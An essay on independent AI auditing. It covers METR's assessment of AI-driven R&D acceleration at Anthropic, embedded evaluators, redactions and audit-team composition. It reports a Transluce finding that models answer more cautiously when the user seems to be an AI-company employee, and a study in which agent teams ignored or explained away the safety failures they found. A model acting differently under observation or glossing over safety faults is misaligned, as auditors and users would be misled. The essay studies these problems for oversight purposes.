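METR also reviewed a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report on its own risks about how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. This speed-up matters because safety work could fall behind. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about their use of the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

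Between 12 August and 29 October, METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

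The main measurement was the growth of an index that combines many benchmark results. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

An early-warning threshold is hard to apply to a measurement this uncertain. Suppose a company had promised extra precautions once progress doubled in speed. An estimate of 1.9 falls just short, but if we treat the confidence interval as a rough guide to probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The company would also have to say whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and counting only that share would reduce the estimate to about 1.7. A sensible rule would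 therefore trigger the precautions when the upper end of the interval passes 2, so that the company could not use uncertainty as a reason to wait.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

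The August risk report that METR was reviewing also shows why access matters. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

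### Models that respond to who is asking

An auditor with full access can still get misleading results if the model behaves differently during the audit. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

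A small gap between average rates can hide a serious difference. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers on only five of 100 tasks. On those five, it does so 20% of the time for an ordinary customer but 10% of the time for someone who appears to be a lab employee. Averaged across all 100 tasks, the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a gap of only half a percentage point. Yet an auditor who appeared to be a lab employee would see dangerous answers half as often as customers do.

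To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap across all 100 tasks, the auditor would need about 4,700 prompts for each identity. Testing only the five risky tasks would take about 200. So auditors need far fewer prompts to look for this effect once they know where a model is likely to fail.

An auditor could run every high-risk task under at least three identities, such as an ordinary customer, a lab employee and a user who gives no information, and judge the model on its worst result. Embedded evaluators need to be especially careful, because a model may behave more cautiously if they test it through a staff account that identifies them as employees.

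Reading the model's reasoning is becoming less useful as a check. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, because real conversations show whether a test result holds in ordinary use, but auditors have to construct tests for dangers that have not happened yet.

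### Can an embedded auditor stay independent?

Six METR employees now have desks, equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

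The best argument for embedding auditors is that outsiders learn very little from documents alone. Chiodo, who also thinks an audit team should mirror the development team, says that giving auditors a million documents is the same as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. But he warns that auditors who go to staff drinks every Friday will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

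In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before this. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

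METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply free access and computing credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This avoids the problem in New York, where employers choose and pay their own auditors. But an evaluator whose work depends on continued access still has a reason not to annoy the company.

METR's published record is some evidence against capture. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and in November it said that the company may have crossed a warning threshold. But the first finding came before the embedding and the second only weeks after Anthropic announced the embedding, while capture would normally take years to develop.

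Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors. Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

Some changes would help even without a new regulator. Anthropic could sign fixed contracts that it cannot end early, evaluators could rotate after a year or two, and their colleagues who have never worked inside the company could review the findings before publication. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access is not enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

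### Secrets and redactions

Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but Amodei says it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The company has good reason to redact some details, because a report that explained exactly how it had sped up its research could help every competitor do the same, which would defeat the purpose of slowing down.

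METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could accelerate other developers. By contrast, METR reported few important redactions in its exercise with four companies earlier that year.

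METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check.

Chiodo thinks that a company that, in its first proposal, reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, because few companies would let outsiders see anything sensitive without that right. Edwards, whose objection is more specific, expects political and commercial concerns to determine what is redacted, rather than technical ones, and the company currently makes that decision itself.

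A government agency or another evaluator could settle disputed redactions by reading the full report, deciding whether each redaction protected a genuine secret, and publishing the number it rejected. Outsiders can handle such material. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality it uses to protect sensitive information. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased models by codename.

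### Would early mandates build a profession?

METR relies on donations and a small staff, so it could not audit every frontier developer every year. Complying with laws like the one in Illinois will take many more auditors, most of whom will presumably charge for their work.

The Transparency Coalition hopes AI auditors will become like financial auditors, who risk their reputations each time they approve a set of accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example also supports the sceptics, because the fear of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving those books.

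AI auditors have no equivalent of the settled rules that financial auditors use to decide what a correct set of accounts contains. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. If a law requires annual audits before good tests exist, developers may buy the cheapest audit, and auditors may settle for easy checks, such as whether a policy document exists.

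Waiting also has drawbacks, because auditors learn by auditing. METR has developed its methods over the past year, going from criticising a company's survey in May to producing its own estimate in November. A mandate would also make reluctant companies cooperate. Illinois is probably right to start now, provided that each auditor has to publish the tests, the thresholds and the parts of the system that nobody examined. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

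California's register could help customers find competent auditors, but much depends on how the state defines an audit. A broad definition could require journalists and academics to register before testing models, even though outsiders like them carried out many of the most influential early audits.

Liability law could also discourage box-ticking. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A developer that could still lose in court after passing its annual audit would have a reason to pay for a thorough one.

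## What different specialists add to an audit team

The new accords and laws on auditing say little about who should be on an audit team. Organisations often choose data scientists, who know the most about models. Brennen warns that many data scientists are biased in favour of AI, and that people with similar backgrounds and views can fall into "Model Groupthink", putting consensus ahead of raising legitimate concerns. IQT Labs therefore used multidisciplinary teams, which combine data scientists with specialists such as lawyers, designers and security engineers.

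Brennen adds that an audit team needs an "adversarial mindset" as well as a mix of people. The IQT teams began each audit by assuming that the tool was full of risks and that any AI tool could cause real harm, which motivated them to look for problems others might miss.

Maurice Chiodo proposes a stricter rule, that an audit team should match the development team role for role. He told Krywko that a team can't audit a role it lacks. The rule makes sense for technical work, but an audit team chosen this way will also have the development team's gaps. If no nurse helped to build a hospital algorithm, the rule wouldn't put one on the audit team, so it is better treated as a minimum.

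A mixed audit team is better than a team of similar auditors only if its members miss different faults. Suppose two auditors each miss 30% of a tool's faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will overlook only 9% of the faults. If they have the same blind spots, they will still miss 30% between them, so the second auditor adds nothing. Replacing the second auditor with a weaker one, who misses half of all faults but whose misses are unrelated to the first auditor's, would cut the total to 15%.

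### Specialists notice different failures

Some evidence from medicine suggests that different specialists notice different problems. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked different groups to judge answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. On one set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and health equity specialists in 22.0%. On a larger set designed to provoke bias, the rates were similar, at 14.1% and 12.6%. Physicians reported more bias than the equity specialists in answers to ordinary medical questions, so neither group could replace the other.

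Members of the public, who rated only the set of 240, reported bias more often than either group of experts. They may have noticed more bias, or they may have reported it as a precaution when they lacked the expertise to judge. There was no answer key, so a higher rate does not prove that a group was right.

Adding a profession also doesn't guarantee that the team will catch a fault. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about skin thickness in Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged it, so a majority vote would have cleared the answer. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of noticing such an error, the chance that at least one of five will notice it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). An audit team should therefore investigate any objection that comes with a reason, even if only one member raises it.

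Mixed teams can find faults. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, a form of testing called red-teaming. They judged 20.1% of 1,504 responses inappropriate, but this figure can't show whether clinicians alone would have found as many faults.

### Outsiders question the purpose

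People who did not build a system are more likely to ask whether it measures the right thing. In workshops for *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), ordinary users audited search rankings and asked who benefited, who was excluded and who bore the burdens. Their answers showed where measures such as relevance missed what mattered to users. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients asked such questions about Smart Check, and somebody needed to ask them about the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness.

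The same users were worse at spotting an attack. They trusted a ranking model that had seemed competent earlier, and that trust made them easier to fool with manipulated content. An audit team would still need a security engineer to spot attacks.

### Affected people recognise harms nobody measured

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how people discover harmful behaviour in systems they use and investigate it together. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), users have found such problems in search engines, review sites and translation software after expert auditors missed them. These examples are all successes, and nobody knows how many problems users missed. Millions of users also spend far more time using a system than a few auditors do.

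In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students looked for harmful behaviour in an image generator and wrote 164 reports. One student, who came from Pakistan, thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. The student reported this as unfair. Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI at work found the reports useful. The students had help, including a side-by-side view and examples from expert audits, and no expert team tested the same model for comparison.

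Automated judges may miss harms that affected people notice. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), a study with 190 participants, found that toxicity classifiers and language models gave ableist comments much lower toxicity ratings than disabled people did. An auditor who relied on those models to score a chatbot's replies would probably underestimate the harm.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test at Google. They gave 225 people instructions for attacking a language model, some of which asked them to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest. The researchers also compared how insiders and outsiders rated the resulting conversations.

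| Rule | Outsiders who said the model broke it | Insiders who said the model broke it |
|---|---|---|
| No hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| No stereotypes | 41% | 44% |

The difference for hate speech is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for stereotypes could easily be. The paper gives two figures for outsiders on both rules together, 30% and 39%, and the higher one fits the separate results much better. Insiders were no more successful than outsiders at provoking the model, so their advantage in this experiment was in recognising harm.

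Provoking a model can hurt the people who do it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, who face prejudice for not having attended a prestigious university in Seoul. The participants designed attacks based on their own experiences and judged 52 of 82 successful. One participant invented a conversation in which a parent interviews a private tutor and then mocks the tutor's university to a friend.

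The participants' distress rose sharply over 45 minutes, and they came to think that others valued their group less. Five reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though screening had excluded applicants at higher risk. Many also felt empowered, and 14 wanted more time. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, but the results from Google suggest a way to reduce the burden. Other testers could write most of the attacks, and affected people could rate a limited number of replies, with pay and the right to stop.

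### What reduced bias among 400 engineers

A common argument for diverse teams is that women and members of minorities will build fairer systems. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in *Biased Programmers?* (2020), a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were attending a university bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. Each built a model to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people.

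The researchers randomly assigned engineers different data and advice. The biased data covered an unrepresentative subset of people, as when an employer has performance records only for applicants it hired.

| Training data | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from less scattered errors and not from less bias |
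| Biased | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting the data | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

Engineers who received the guide but didn't follow it produced worse models than those who received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues also varied the incentives within every group. Better data helped most, and a third of its benefit unexpectedly came from engineers with good data working longer and responding more to incentives.

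The experiment found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment is weak evidence about them in particular.

However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and this was especially true of men. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore worked better than averaging two men's. If two models have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

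σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

If two auditors' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores removes 10% of that variance. If the correlation is 0.4, averaging removes 30%. A mix of specialists whose errors are less correlated can therefore help even if no individual is fairer or more skilled.

Cowgill and colleagues compared model builders by sex and ethnicity, so their study didn't cover auditors or differences between professions. Their results still give reason not to appoint one woman or one Black engineer and expect that person to find the bias. An audit team would probably gain more from checking how the developers collected their data.

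People who work in diverse teams tend to be more enthusiastic about diversity. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 staff at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal for *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026). The staff credited diversity with helping them to spot bias and think about users. But asking what role diversity played invites favourable answers, and the study did not measure whether the teams' software was less biased.

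### Getting professions to work together

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) explains why a mixed team may struggle to agree on a test. Its 23 participants included data scientists, designers and product managers. Technical staff mostly judged fairness from a model's outputs. Designers and product managers thought about how the model might harm users, but often didn't know how to measure those harms.

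Some participants solved this by evaluating the model together. One product manager held meetings where the whole team discussed what false positives and false negatives would mean for their use case. The product staff set a fairness requirement at each stage, and the engineers had specific instructions for meeting it, which is close to turning a framework into an audit step. Another product manager warned that the numbers used in such discussions help persuade engineers but leave out much of what fairness means to users.

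The participants did not include lawyers, and there is little evidence about what lawyers add. In the FakeFinder audit, lawyers suggested comparing error rates, which revealed the widest gap, but they also suggested a hiring threshold that missed it.

Cooperation across fields still seems rare in red-teaming. None of the 22 researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with experts outside computer science to red-team language models. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's make-up can significantly affect which risks it covers.

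### Practising with a role-play

Specialists can rehearse working together before a real failure. In the FakeFinder role-play at the National Defense University, Brennan and colleagues gave each participant one of seven roles: data scientist, senior analyst, legal adviser, communications officer, security specialist, foreign liaison officer or deputy director. A moderator then introduced plot twists that raised the stakes.

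The student who played the senior analyst distrusted the tool and tried to get more time for human analysts to check the video. She also tried to make sure any mistake would count as the tool's failure, not her team's, which brought her into conflict with the data scientist. She thought the group decided more slowly because its members did not know each other.

The exercise is useful training because a team that has argued about a fictional incident may assign responsibility faster in a real one. But nobody measured whether the students later made better decisions, and the published reactions come from only two of them. The group's wrong decision isn't evidence against mixed teams, because there was no other team's decision to compare it with.

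### Was it the mix or the effort?

IQT's audits have the same weakness. Skilled people spent months looking for faults in each tool, and a group of data scientists with as much time and the same adversarial mindset might have found just as many. Brennen can reasonably reply that some findings required particular skills, such as the hardware knowledge behind the attacks on SkyScan. That is a good reason to hire people with those skills, but it doesn't show that groupthink would have spoiled an audit by data scientists.

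Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment that plants 20 faults in a tool and gives 50 teams two days to find them. Half the teams would be all data scientists and half would be mixed. In each half, the researchers would tell some teams to assume the tool was flawed and give the others neutral instructions. If the number of faults found typically varied by about 2.5 between similar teams, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of two faults between mixed and unmixed teams.

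### Can a cheaper team do the job?

Mixed teams are expensive, and Krywko reports that qualified auditors are already hard to find. A partial substitute is to give an ordinary team a better list of risks to start from. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) randomly assigned 11 teams of young chatbot users to one of two lists of risks from AI companions. AI practitioners wrote one list, and language models playing people such as parents, pharmacists and policymakers generated the other.

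Teams given the simulated list identified an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams given the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the whole difference came from knock-on effects. Eleven teams is a small sample, and identifying more risks is not necessarily better. But the teams were similar and only the lists differed, which suggests that some of what people credit to a team's membership may depend on where its discussion starts. Zhou and colleagues warn against substituting simulated people for real ones.

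An audit lead can also save money by hiring specialists for particular questions. Before the audit, the lead would list the ways the tool could fail in its use case and, next to each, name someone who could recognise that failure. If a failure could damage people's health or make them lose their job or benefits, and it has no name next to it, the audit should not start until the lead has found someone. For less serious failures without a name, the report could state that nobody examined them.

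### Who is responsible, and who can act?

In a larger team, everyone may also assume that safety is someone else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, observed this in teams of AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a sepsis classifier that would find at least 95% of cases and keep costs down, two goals that conflicted. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the detection rate of the team's classifiers was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With a less capable model, Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

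Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures and more likely to ignore or explain away those they found. It did not reliably help to add reviewers, tell every programming agent that it was responsible, or require agents to refer concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the system.

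These teams were AI agents building a system, and people auditing one may behave differently. Human teams could still easily copy the remedy by making one named person responsible for the overall verdict, with written criteria and the power to order more tests.

Lawyers may advise colleagues not to write down a finding that could be used in court. But legal privilege can also help, since a company may agree to a confidential test that it would otherwise refuse. A reasonable compromise is for the lawyer to help choose the test and threshold in advance, while the test lead keeps a full record of the results. Some companies will refuse to keep this record unless the law requires it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

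Specialists also achieve little if nobody has to listen to them, as ChatGPT's testers discovered in April 2025. In the 2023 study of cooperation between professions, one data scientist's company repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. A colleague then suggested adding its questions to a privacy form that every team already had to complete before a launch. The company agreed, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness. Every team now had to answer the fairness questions before launching, although a team could presumably still answer them badly and launch.
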